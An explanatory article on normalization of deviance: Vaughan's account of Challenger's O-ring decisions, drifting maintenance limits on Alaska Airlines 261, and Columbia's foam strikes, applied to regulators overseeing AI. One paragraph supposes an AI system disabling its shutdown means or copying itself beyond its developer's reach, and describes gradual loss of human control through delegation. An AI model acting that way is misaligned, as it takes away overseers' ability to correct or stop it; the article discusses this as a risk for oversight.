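# Normalization of deviance and drifting acceptance criteria in oversight organizations

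## Normalization of deviance and acceptance criteria

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which people in an organization come to treat a departure from their own standard as normal because it keeps recurring without disaster. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan drew the idea from the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. She published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. In 2003 the US space agency, NASA, lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and seven more astronauts. The accident investigators, whose staff included Vaughan, found that engineers and managers had come to accept a different defect in much the same way. In *System Effects*, Vaughan suspects similar slides outside engineering, including doping in professional sport and the conduct of the energy company Enron.

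An organization that works under a safety limit can drift in this way, and so can the regulator or inspector that enforces it. Governments and companies are now setting up such inspectors for AI, and the inspectors' work will include judging how many decisions people can safely hand over to AI systems.

### What the term covers

The deviance began when a part came back from a shuttle flight in a state that its designers had not predicted. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) defines normalization as a process in which the shuttle's engineers and managers first took such a finding as a signal of potential danger and then, in an official decision, reinterpreted it as acceptable. Under this definition, people who never noticed the damage would not have normalized it, though they might have been negligent or unlucky.

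Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes a repeating cycle in shuttle flight decisions. After a flight, the team found damage and classed it as an escalated risk. Engineers looked for a cause, usually found a local one, fixed it, and concluded from tests and calculations that the problem was within tolerable limits. The team recommended flight, and the shuttle returned. The team then judged the next damage against the analysis that had justified that flight. Vaughan regards the first cycle as the critical one, when the engineers, who had expected no damage, found some and accepted it.

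None of this required anyone to break a rule, which surprised Vaughan. In an interview for Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalled that the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers". She concluded from more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents in the National Archives that the supposed violations followed NASA's own procedures. Part of the misunderstanding was over the word "waivers", which named a formal NASA procedure. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she describes members of the Commission taking it to mean that NASA was recklessly waving aside requirements.

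The Commission did, however, find that Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre responsible for the shuttle's boosters, had placed formal constraints on six launches and told nobody outside the centre, although a NASA document required it to inform the program office. This finding is compatible with Vaughan's larger point, since the decisions that widened the limit went through the prescribed reviews each time.

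Normalization also differs from a knowing gamble, in which people believe the danger is real and accept it for a possible gain. Vaughan argues that the managers who pressed for the Challenger launch thought it was safe. Her stronger evidence is that the engineers who protested the night before the launch had themselves, for years, examined the damage from earlier flights and formally recommended flying. She also points out that the managers could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit. This evidence is weaker because the engineers wanted at least 53 degrees, so an afternoon launch would not have satisfied them either.

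Vaughan argues that production pressure, meaning pressure from schedule, cost or competition to keep an activity going, shaped what both engineers and managers regarded as reasonable before they began to weigh their options. Its influence is therefore less obvious than if they had knowingly taken risks. Threats of punishment do little to prevent this because the people involved believe they are complying.

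### A vocabulary for moving limits

A restaurant owner might let the kitchen serve food from the walk-in cold room only if the thermometer reads 5°C or less at the morning check. That rule is an acceptance criterion, the stated condition under which people judge a risk tolerable and let an activity go ahead.

One morning the thermometer reads 6°C. The reading is an anomaly, an observation outside what the design or the standard allows. A repair will take a week, so the owner signs a waiver, formal permission to keep using the room until then although it does not meet the requirement. During that week somebody leaves the door ajar overnight and a tray of chicken warms to 15°C. The customers who ordered it happen to cancel, and the cook throws the chicken out. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not.

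Nobody falls ill. The repair slips by a month, the room reads 7°C, and the owner has to decide again. The room is now two degrees above the 5°C rule but only one degree above the 6°C the owner last accepted. The rule is a fixed reference, an original standard or measurement with which people compare every later case. The last accepted temperature is a moving reference, because people update it whenever they accept a new case. An owner who uses the moving reference sees an increase of only one degree at 7°C, at 8°C and at 9°C, and accepting each one can sound sensible. By then the limit has risen by four degrees without anyone deciding to raise it that far, and this kind of movement is called drift.

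Drift also makes anomaly records unreliable. Once 8°C counts as normal, nobody logs a reading of 7°C as an anomaly, so the log shows fewer anomalies as the room gets warmer. Defining anomalies relative to past experience can have the same effect. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described anomalies as unexpected events or "unexplained departures from past experience". After several flights with slight damage, such damage no longer departs from past experience.

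The crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261 in 2000 shows how far a limit can move in small steps. The airliner fell into the Pacific after a worn screw-and-nut mechanism in its tail failed. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing that mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* traced how that interval later changed.

| Year | Flight hours between lubrications | Increase over the previous interval | Multiple of the original 300 hours |
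|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300 | – | 1 |
| 1985 | 700 | 133% | 2.3 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 20% | 4.0 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 33% | 5.3 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | 59% | 8.5 |

The third column compares each interval with the one before it, and the fourth compares each with the original. The 1996 change also switched the unit from flight hours to calendar months, setting the interval at eight months, so it had to be converted before it could be compared with the original figure. The regulator agreed to a parallel series of extensions for the check that measured thread wear. The long interval was only part of the problem, since the screw recovered from the sea floor showed no sign of adequate grease even from the last scheduled lubrication. A limit can also move for good reasons, such as new tests showing that the old one was needlessly strict, and the table alone does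 not show whether these changes were justified.

### The shuttle and its reviews

The winged orbiter carried the crew and launched attached to a large external fuel tank and two solid-fuel rocket boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel cases. At each joint between cases, two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, were meant to stop hot gas from escaping, and a layer of putty was supposed to keep the gas from reaching the rings. Before the Challenger accident, engineers came to accept burning of these rings. The fuel tank was covered in insulating foam, and pieces broke off during ascent and struck the orbiter, whose fragile heat shield had to survive the return through the atmosphere. Columbia broke up on re-entry after foam had damaged its left wing.

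NASA classified components by the consequences of their failure. A Criticality 1 component was one whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. A Criticality 1R component, with R for redundancy, had a backup, so both had to fail to cause the same loss. Criticality 1 components did not meet NASA's fail-safe design requirement and could fly only under a waiver. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the booster joint was first classified as 1R because it had a second O-ring. Marshall reclassified it as Criticality 1 in December 1982, after tests convinced its managers that the second ring stopped working as a backup once pressure had built up in the booster.

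Before each launch, the case for flying went up through four levels of Flight Readiness Review. For the boosters, it started with engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, then went to the project office at Marshall, the shuttle program office at Johnson Space Center and finally NASA headquarters. Reviewers were expected to attack the analysis, and they did. Everyone in these meetings accepted that flying a shuttle carried some risk. *The Acceptable Risk Process*, a 1981 NASA document, acknowledged that some risk would remain after the engineers had done all they could, and required them to judge before each flight whether that risk was acceptable.

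In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist and Commission member Richard Feynman found a "gradually decreasing strictness" in the criteria that the reviews applied. He also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. An engineer and a manager could both sign a form calling the risk acceptable even though their estimates of it differed by a factor of a thousand.

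The upper tiers also depended on the lower ones for their engineering information. Vaughan calls the result structural secrecy, in which division of labour and hierarchy keep overseers from seeing how serious a problem is, even though nobody conceals it.

### Other theories of slow failure

Before Vaughan, the British sociologist Turner noticed that disasters can take years to develop. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared public inquiries into three major disasters and found rigid institutional beliefs and neglected complaints from outsiders in their background. He used the term "incubation period" for the long stretch in which events that conflict with accepted beliefs about hazards accumulate unnoticed.

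*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes a mechanism for drift. Pressure to cut costs moves people away from bankruptcy, and the wish to save effort moves them away from overwork, but both move them toward the boundary of safe operation, while each person sees only a small part of the whole. In *Friendly Fire*, a study of a friendly-fire shootdown, the US Army officer Snook described practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Dekker used the phrase "drift into failure" for the slow movement of operations toward the edge of their safety margin through normal people doing normal work under scarcity and competition.

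The theories overlap considerably but differ in what changes. In practical drift, daily practice departs from the written procedure while the procedure stays the same, so an auditor who compares the work with the manual has a fair chance of catching the difference. With the shuttle's boosters and the airliner's tail screw, the official limit changed too. An auditor using the current manual would have found no violation, and only someone with the old manual could have seen how far the limit had moved.

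### Overseers and the loss of human control

An oversight body is a unit, regulator, evaluator or auditor whose task is to judge whether someone else's activity stays within acceptable limits. The upper tiers of the Flight Readiness Review did this inside NASA, while aviation regulators do it from outside the organizations they oversee. External bodies are also vulnerable to commercial pressure. In the shipping accidents that Rasmussen examined, shipowners had gained influence over the classification societies that certify ships, and competition in a depressed market had made insurers and national administrations ineffective as checks.

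One thing at stake for bodies that oversee AI is human control, meaning people's practical ability to understand, correct, stop or reverse what an AI system does. People could lose it suddenly, if a system disabled the means of shutting it down or copied itself beyond its developer's reach. They could also lose it gradually, by delegating to AI systems decisions and actions that people used to take or approve. Suppose a company lets an AI system prepare its payments and has a clerk approve each one. Later the clerk approves only the large payments, and later still just checks a sample once a month. By the time something goes badly wrong, the staff who could have rebuilt the accounts by hand may have left. Some researchers fear that whole societies could lose control in the same way, which they call gradual disempowerment.

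Gradual loss is harder to notice than sudden loss, so detecting it depends more on the person monitoring. Delegation is often worthwhile, and a further step breaches a standard only if someone set one beforehand. Whoever judges that step must compare it with arrangements that may be years old, while colleagues, clients and the overseer's own staff have all grown used to the newest ones. It is therefore unclear whether a body that monitors gradual change can keep its own standard from drifting.

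## How accepted O-ring damage grew before Challenger

The designers of the shuttle's booster joints expected that hot gas would never touch the O-rings, so their original standard allowed no damage. By the summer of 1985, gas had burned 0.171 inch into one ring, and NASA was still launching shuttles. *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces the decisions in between through memoranda, review charts and testimony.

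In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan divides each round of these decisions into five steps:

1. A signal of potential danger appears, such as damage on a returned booster.
2. Officials formally acknowledge the danger.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle launches.

The damage officials accept in step 4 becomes the reference for the next round, and they no longer compare new damage with the original standard of no damage.

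### A joint that opened under pressure

In 1977 Thiokol engineers filled a booster case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a burning motor. The case was strong enough, but the interlocking metal edges of its joint bent apart by as much as 0.052 inch, an effect that engineers called joint rotation. The designers had predicted that the edges would press together and squeeze the O-rings.

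At ignition, gas pressure pushed on the putty in the joint, and the putty compressed the air in front of it. That air drove the primary O-ring into the gap between the metal parts and sealed it. If the gap widened, the primary ring had more space to fill, and the secondary ring behind it could lose contact with the metal.

Thiokol's engineers doubted that joint rotation would cause significant problems and planned no further tests of it. Engineers at Marshall disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and recommended a redesign. He then drafted two memoranda, which John Miller, head of Marshall's solid rocket motor branch, signed in January 1978 and January 1979. In the first, Ray and Miller saw "no valid reason for not designing to accepted standards". The Commission found no reply to either memorandum, and the design stayed as it was. The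 memoranda are hard to reconcile with an account in which engineers and managers came to share one belief about the joint, because at this stage they still disagreed.

NASA nevertheless classified the joint in November 1980 as Criticality 1R, the category for parts with a backup. Officials conceded in the classification entry that nobody could verify that the backup seal would work once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure.

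### The first burned ring

After the second shuttle flight, STS-2, in November 1981, engineers found erosion 0.053 inch deep on a primary O-ring a little over a quarter of an inch thick. The ring came from a field joint, one of the joints that crews assembled at the launch site. Engineers never found deeper erosion on a primary ring in a field joint of any booster they recovered.

This first acceptance of flight damage, which Vaughan regards as critical, left little trace in the formal reviews. No level of the Flight Readiness Review for the third flight considered the erosion, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. Steps 2 and 4 of the cycle are hard to identify in this case. Thiokol's engineers did investigate, suspecting that a thin jet of hot gas could reach the ring through holes in the putty, and began testing other ways of laying the putty.

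When Marshall reclassified the joint as Criticality 1 in December 1982, NASA needed a waiver to keep flying it. L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two shuttle officials told investigators that NASA had approved the waiver so the flight could go ahead. Weeks denied any connection and recalled that people in the program had considered the booster one of their smallest worries.

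The stricter label changed few people's views of the joint. Glynn Lunney, who dealt with the waiver at Johnson, told the Commission that he had still expected the secondary ring to work except when the dimensions of the parts combined badly. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, and George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, took the same view. Nobody wrote this exception into the waiver. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the justification for flying on one working seal, said he had thought the joint already qualified for a 1R rating again. All four were speaking after the accident, when they had reason to say they had trusted a backup. But reviewers also cited redundancy in charts they wrote in 1985, which makes it more likely that the belief was real.

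### A number for acceptable damage

Erosion was infrequent until February 1984, when flight 41-B (named under NASA's new numbering system) returned with damage in a field joint and in a nozzle joint, where the nozzle meets the rest of the booster. Thiokol filed a problem report and argued for flying. By its calculations, a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch missing had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, about three times the pressure in the motor.

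Keith Coates of Marshall complained that Thiokol had not shown how well a ring with 0.065 inch of erosion would seal, and that Ray still disputed Thiokol's figures for joint rotation. On March 30 the top-level reviewers approved the next flight, 41-C, and accepted that some erosion might occur. All five of Vaughan's steps are visible in this round. By the end of it, the reviewers had a numerical tolerance for erosion, although the designers had allowed none.

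The gap between 0.090 and 0.095 inch is a margin of about 5.5 percent. But when a member of the Commission asked Mulloy to quantify what he had called a wide margin, he put it at a factor of two and a half. He was dividing 0.125 inch, the deepest cut with which a test ring had sealed, by 0.053 inch, the worst erosion yet seen in a field joint. The 5.5 percent margin in the 1984 argument was based instead on the worst erosion that Thiokol thought could happen.

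In April 1984 headquarters also asked for a formal review of how the joints sealed. Thiokol gave its final answer in August 1985, and the shuttle flew nine times in the meantime.

### How the leak check added to the damage

Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the space between the two rings to check the joint for leaks. At low pressure the putty could hold the air in even if the primary ring was not sealing, so a bad joint could pass. Thiokol recommended a stronger test and NASA agreed. By 1984 technicians were testing field joints at 200 pounds per square inch, up from 50. The higher pressure broke through the putty and showed whether the primary ring was sealing, but it also left holes through which hot gas could reach the ring at ignition.

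The Commission's flight-by-flight table lists field-joint damage on one of the first nine flights and on six of the next fifteen, counting one ring that showed only signs of heat. (The Commission's text says the later share was over half, but its table supports a lower figure.) In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent to 56 percent after technicians raised the leak-test pressure from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, and to 88 percent at 200. These figures do not isolate the effect of the pressure, because the flights were few and NASA had also switched to a different putty in 1983. But Mulloy and Brian Russell, an engineering manager at Thiokol, testified that they had known about the link between higher test pressure and damage.

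Vaughan explains that the erosion did not alarm the engineers because they thought a properly seated ring with some erosion was safer than an untouched ring that might not seal. They had also predicted more erosion, so when it came, they took it as confirmation that they understood the joint. She calls such findings routine signals. But the reasoning relied on the secondary ring as a backup, and under NASA's own classification they could no longer assume there was one.

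### Cold weather and a ring that never sealed

Flight 51-C launched on January 24, 1985, with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest of any launch up to then. In both boosters, hot gas blew past the primary ring of a field joint before the ring had sealed, which engineers call blow-by. Blow-by is worse than hot gas striking a ring that has already sealed, because the gas erodes the rubber while the ring is still moving into place. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, found the grease between the rings as black as coal. For the first time, heat had reached a secondary ring.

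Mulloy asked for a summary of every earlier case. In February Thiokol's engineers told Marshall that cold had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. They concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Their briefing for one of the Marshall reviews was 18 pages long. By the time the case reached the top-level review, managers had cut it to one page, which left out temperature. They justified the risk by limited exposure and redundancy, and cited the 41-C review. But the 0.090-inch maximum in that review applied only to rings that sealed, and officials were now using it as a precedent for gas getting past a ring that had not sealed in time.

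Vaughan describes the cold as a weak signal. The shuttle had stood through three nights of 19 to 20°F, weather that seemed unlikely to return to Florida, and Boisjoly recalled no rush to get temperature data. Thiokol's own experiments suggest that the signal soon became stronger. Early in 1985 its engineers squeezed O-rings between metal plates, then moved the plates apart roughly as a joint would open, to see whether a secondary ring could keep up. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered when they stopped the test after ten minutes. In flight the ring had well under a second to seal. Russell sent these results to Marshall in August, but when Thiokol presented its erosion work there in September, nobody mentioned temperature.

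The deepest erosion occurred on a warm-weather flight, 51-B, which launched at 75°F on April 29, 1985. When engineers took apart its left nozzle joint in June, they found that the primary ring had lost 0.171 inch and had never sealed. The secondary ring had held but had lost 0.032 inch. Thiokol's latest model predicted at most 0.070 inch of erosion on a primary ring, revised down from 0.090. Engineers concluded that a leak check at 100 psi had failed to detect a defective ring, and they raised the pressure to 200 psi for later nozzle joints. At the top-level review on July 2, managers presented this explanation without mentioning how far the erosion had exceeded the prediction.

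Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the Commission, later asked Mulloy why the failure of the nozzle analysis had not cast doubt on the similar analysis for the field joints. Mulloy replied that the field joints were already getting the stronger leak check. His answer addressed the cause he had settled on for 51-B, but not the possibility that a good ring might move too slowly in the cold.

### The launch constraint

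In July 1985, after the 51-B inspection, Mulloy and a Marshall committee imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying with an unresolved problem. Under Marshall's 1980 definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy waived the O-ring constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's.

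Mulloy told the Commission that the constraint required him to present the latest damage at each readiness review and check that it lay within "our experience base" and that the earlier analysis still held. Showing that damage resembled what officials had already seen was much easier than showing, as the definition required, that the problem would not happen on the next flight. Each flight that came back with worse damage enlarged the experience base, so the check became easier to pass as the damage worsened. Robert Hotz, another member of the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that his criteria for flight had gone up along with the damage. Mulloy agreed that this was correct for the case in which the primary ring had failed to seal.

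The table sets the main findings before January 1986 beside the standard that people applied to each.

| Date | Finding | Standard applied | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Joint opens by up to 0.052 inch in a test | Joint should close under pressure | Keep the design |
| Nov 1981 (STS-2) | 0.053 inch of erosion on a primary ring | No hot gas should reach the rings | Fly, without discussing it at the next readiness review |
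| Dec 1982 | Secondary ring is not a dependable backup | Fail-safe design requirement | Waive the requirement in March 1983 |
| Feb 1984 (41-B) | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | At most 0.090 inch expected; ring seals with 0.095 missing | Fly, accepting some erosion |
| Jan 1985 (51-C) | Blow-by in two field joints; heat on a secondary ring | The 41-C review of 1984 | Accept the risk |
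| Apr 1985 (51-B) | 0.171 inch on a primary ring, 0.032 on a secondary | At most 0.070 inch expected on a primary ring | Impose a launch constraint, then waive it for each flight |

In December 1985, Marshall's engineering director wanted long-open problems closed. Russell drafted a request to close the O-ring problems, listing 17 reasons, although Thiokol was still working on a fix. Allan McDonald, who directed the motor project at Thiokol, sent the request to Marshall. When the Commission's chairman asked Russell why anyone would close a problem at that point, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, 1986, five days before the Challenger launch, somebody at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry an error and said it was why the constraint was missing from Challenger's readiness review. But that review took place on January 15, when the tracking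 system showed only that Thiokol had asked for closure.

By then, some of Thiokol's engineers no longer believed the official position. On July 31, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, that it had been a mistake to fly without fear of failure. He warned that the same sequence in a field joint could kill the crew. In October, Robert Ebeling, who managed final assembly of the motors, opened a report on the repair team's slow progress with the word "HELP!" Ebeling came to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, but admitted that he had not told the right people. Thiokol continued to certify the boosters as ready in the formal reviews.

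### The eve of the launch

On January 27, 1986, managers postponed the Challenger launch to the next morning because of crosswinds. The forecast for launch time was 26°F, and no shuttle had flown with its O-rings colder than 53°F. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reconstructs the night from the participants' testimony.

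At about 8:45 p.m., engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah began explaining their concerns by telephone to managers and engineers at Marshall and at Kennedy Space Center, the launch site in Florida. They argued that cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease, so the primary ring would take longer to seal. By the time the primary ring failed, joint rotation might have disabled the secondary ring too. Lund presented their recommendation not to launch with O-rings below 53°F.

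The engineers had taken the 53°F figure from 51-C, the flight with the worst blow-by. No shuttle had flown colder, but they had no evidence that 53°F was safe. Their case for a halt relied on past flights, as engineers' arguments for launching had for years.

The engineers' case against launching had weaknesses. Someone on the call pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had blow-by. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had much more, but he could not quantify the effect of temperature. The charts also included tests in which rings had sealed at 30°F. Nobody had compared the flights that had O-ring damage with those that had none, which would have shown the link with cold.

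Mulloy did not accept the argument and objected to setting a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch. By McDonald's account, he asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, understood that the motor was qualified for 40 to 90°F.

McDonald, who was at Kennedy with Mulloy and Reinartz, pointed out that that range did not support a launch at 26°F. Mulloy answered that the lower limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because the propellant was so large and insulated so well that hours of extreme cold would barely change its average temperature, regardless of their effect on the joints.

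Thiokol had meanwhile asked for five minutes off the line but took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw they were making no progress. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching. They reasoned that a primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. Mason pointed to the test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inch cut away. That depth was 2.4 times the worst erosion found in a field joint, but less than the nozzle ring on 51-B had lost.

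Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for booster programs, read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. and later signed it. Nobody spoke when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed.

The night followed Vaughan's five steps again, with the forecast as the signal and Kilminster's signature as the official acceptance. Vaughan writes that the boundary of acceptable risk expanded "one more time". But this time the review took hours, and the burden of proof had shifted from those who wanted to proceed to those who wanted to stop. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that the boosters were ready. That evening he and his colleagues were trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not. Boisjoly described the same reversal.

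Vaughan traces it to NASA's insistence on quantitative evidence. The rule made sense for stopping anyone from clearing a launch on a hunch. But on January 27 managers required the same evidence for a recommendation not to launch, when she suggests a hunch should have been enough.

None of this reached the officials who made the final decision. Mulloy told the Commission that he considered it a matter for his own level because no written launch criterion covered joint temperature and Thiokol had agreed to fly. At about 5 a.m., he and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that they had resolved it. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

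### Managers who broke faith or people who followed rules

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) contrasts Vaughan's account with McDonald's memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*, which describes Thiokol as under severe commercial pressure. NASA was considering a second supplier for the motors and had delayed a large order, which together could have cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars. *O-rings and production pressure* finds senior executives at both organizations culpable for putting business ahead of safety.

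The years before January 1986 best support Vaughan's view that the disaster was a mistake made by people who conformed to the rules. Thiokol's engineers called the damage from 51-C acceptable, and McDonald himself forwarded the request to close the problem. The August 1985 briefing at headquarters also supports her view. Managers from Thiokol and Marshall reviewed the history of erosion in detail, warned that the field joint lacked a good secondary seal, and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. If so, poor communication cannot fully explain why flights continued, although the written conclusions left out the effect of cold.

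The evidence about the final night is more mixed. According to Vaughan, some engineers favoured launching but were never called to testify, and all but two thought the analysis was flawed and unlikely to convince managers. During Thiokol's caucus, the senior decision-maker at Marshall was listing people to call to cancel the launch, which is hard to reconcile with a determination to fly at any cost. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room in Utah had spoken in favour of launching. Vaughan's and Boisjoly's accounts are compatible if the engineers who favoured launching kept quiet, and Boisjoly acknowledged that some colleagues had since said they would have supported the decision.

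In a passage quoted in *O-rings and production pressure*, Vaughan also notes that even McDonald and Boisjoly did not accuse anyone of knowingly violating safety rules that night to keep to the schedule. This is evidence against deliberate wrongdoing, but managers can give in to a customer without breaking a rule.

The Commission has the stronger case on what managers passed upward. Marshall failed to report its launch constraints. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the O-ring problem and that it was in the readiness record, but the Commission found no mention of it in several inches of paperwork for the Challenger flight. Thiokol's reversal is also difficult to explain on engineering grounds. By Vaughan's own account, the company had no new data after the caucus, and the change was its largest customer's angry reaction.

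Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found Vaughan mostly persuasive but objected to her argument that there was no misconduct. It often rests on showing that people followed the rules of decision-making, which he says "tends to assume what needs to be proven". He adds that she seems to have had limited access to events at Thiokol, where concern may have been greater than the formal record suggests. Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, reports that Boisjoly and Ray tutored Vaughan in the technology, so she did hear from two of the strongest critics of the joint, but this does not show what Thiokol's executives believed. The memoranda that Boisjoly and Ebeling wrote in 1985 support Meiksins's suspicion, at least for the engineers closest to the problem.

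Normalization explains well how a joint designed to stay undamaged flew for four years with burned rings, mostly on the advice of the engineers who examined them. It explains less well why four managers overruled those engineers in half an hour. But the managers that night drew on two justifications from earlier reviews, the sealing margin and the backup ring, which Thiokol's engineers had helped to introduce.

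## How foam strikes became routine before Columbia

NASA had relaxed its limit for the O-rings, but it came to accept foam loss from the shuttle's fuel tank without changing the rule against shedding debris. That rule was still in the specification when Columbia launched in January 2003, although shuttles had been flying in violation of it since 1981. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) reconstructs how engineers and managers came to describe those violations in milder terms.

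### A tank that should shed nothing

The specification allowed no debris from the tank's critical zone on the launch pad or during ascent, except material that heating would normally wear away. Under a broader requirement, designers had to prevent any shedding that could endanger the crew or the vehicle, or that would delay turnaround, NASA's term for preparing an orbiter to fly again.

The rule was strict because the orbiter's heat shield was fragile. Tiles covered most of the underside, and panels of a composite called reinforced carbon-carbon protected the leading edges of the wings. Some parts were so soft that a lightly pressed thumbnail left a mark. The designers assumed that only tiny pieces would hit the shield, so they built it to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a paper clip falling off a table.

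Columbia made the first shuttle flight in April 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 of its tiles afterwards. Engineers said they would have struggled to clear the orbiter for launch if they had known how much debris the external tank would produce. But NASA had always expected launch, orbit and re-entry to wear out some tiles and had budgeted for replacing them, so repairing debris damage fitted easily into existing maintenance.

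The shuttle program still recognized foam as a concern in 1986. Its manager, Arnold Aldrich, told the commission investigating Challenger that pieces up to a foot long had struck an orbiter's underside. He cited the episode as an example of how well the program handled risk.

By 2003 the shuttle had flown 113 missions. Investigators had images from 79 of them, and 65 of those showed foam coming off. Images from the other 14 showed no loss or were inconclusive, but dents in the tiles suggested that foam had come off on those missions too. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents, 31 of them more than an inch across.

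Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramps, two mounds of foam shaped by hand over the fittings that joined the front of the orbiter to the tank. The left ramp lost foam on 7 of the 72 flights with images clear enough to check, or about 10 percent. Nobody saw the right ramp lose any. NASA had missed two of the seven losses, in 1992 and 1994, and found them only when the Board told it to review its images again.

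### Four labels for a breach

NASA's staff sorted problems with a small set of formal terms:

- **In family:** a reportable problem that people had already experienced, analysed and understood. Performance outside the limits could also count if the shuttle program or the design project specifically approved it.
- **Out of family:** performance outside the expected range, or of a kind that nobody had experienced before.
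- **Accepted risk:** a threat that people knew and understood but could not eliminate completely, arising from circumstances they thought unlikely to recur.
- **No safety-of-flight issue:** a threat that people knew and understood, and that did not endanger the crew or the vehicle.

NASA introduced the term "in family" after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, which meant familiar ones got less. Whether a problem was in family depended on what had happened on earlier flights, so the standard shifted over time. A foam strike might alarm people the first time, but if the orbiter landed safely and a review approved the explanation, the next similar strike was in family. People could accept it without consulting the debris requirement, so they didn't have to change the requirement.

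Officials called foam loss both an "accepted risk" and "no safety-of-flight issue." These labels contradict each other, because only the first means that the problem could be fatal. Foam loss also did not meet the definition of "accepted risk," which required a problem to be understood and unlikely to recur. Foam came off on most flights, and engineers were still investigating why.

### How officials closed the early cases

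When NASA declared an In-Flight Anomaly, a named part of the organization had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten safety. Officials could meet this requirement in several ways.

| Flight | Loss or damage | How NASA dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches of the left ramp | Repaired the tiles; closure records did not mention fixing the foam |
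| STS-32R, January 1990 | Foam loss reaching into the left ramp; 111 hits on the underside | Blamed gas trapped under the foam and made vent holes |
| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches of the left ramp | Called it an accepted risk in one office and no safety issue in another |
| STS-56 and STS-58, 1993 | Foam from other parts of the tank | Called it in family |
| STS-87, November 1997 | 308 hits, 109 of them over an inch | Called it out of family and modified the foam |
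| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches of the left ramp | Assigned an "action" instead of an anomaly |

After STS-7, the people responsible for the orbiter reported the foam anomaly resolved because they had repaired the orbiter. The damage from STS-50 included a nine-inch gouge, the largest area of tile damage up to then. The office that coordinated the shuttle's parts recorded the damage as an accepted risk in Hazard Report 37, and the tank project closed its own anomaly by saying that foam loss was not a safety issue.

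Foam also became known as a turnaround issue, meaning a matter of repairs between flights. This label sounded reassuring, even though the original requirement had specifically forbidden debris that interfered with turnaround.

After STS-87, the out-of-family label led the tank project to thin the foam in the affected area and add vent holes over nine missions, while the anomaly stayed open. Officials then closed it because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", which the Board points out was the level of earlier flights. Even this serious effort to fix the foam had aimed for the usual amount of damage, although the specification allowed none.

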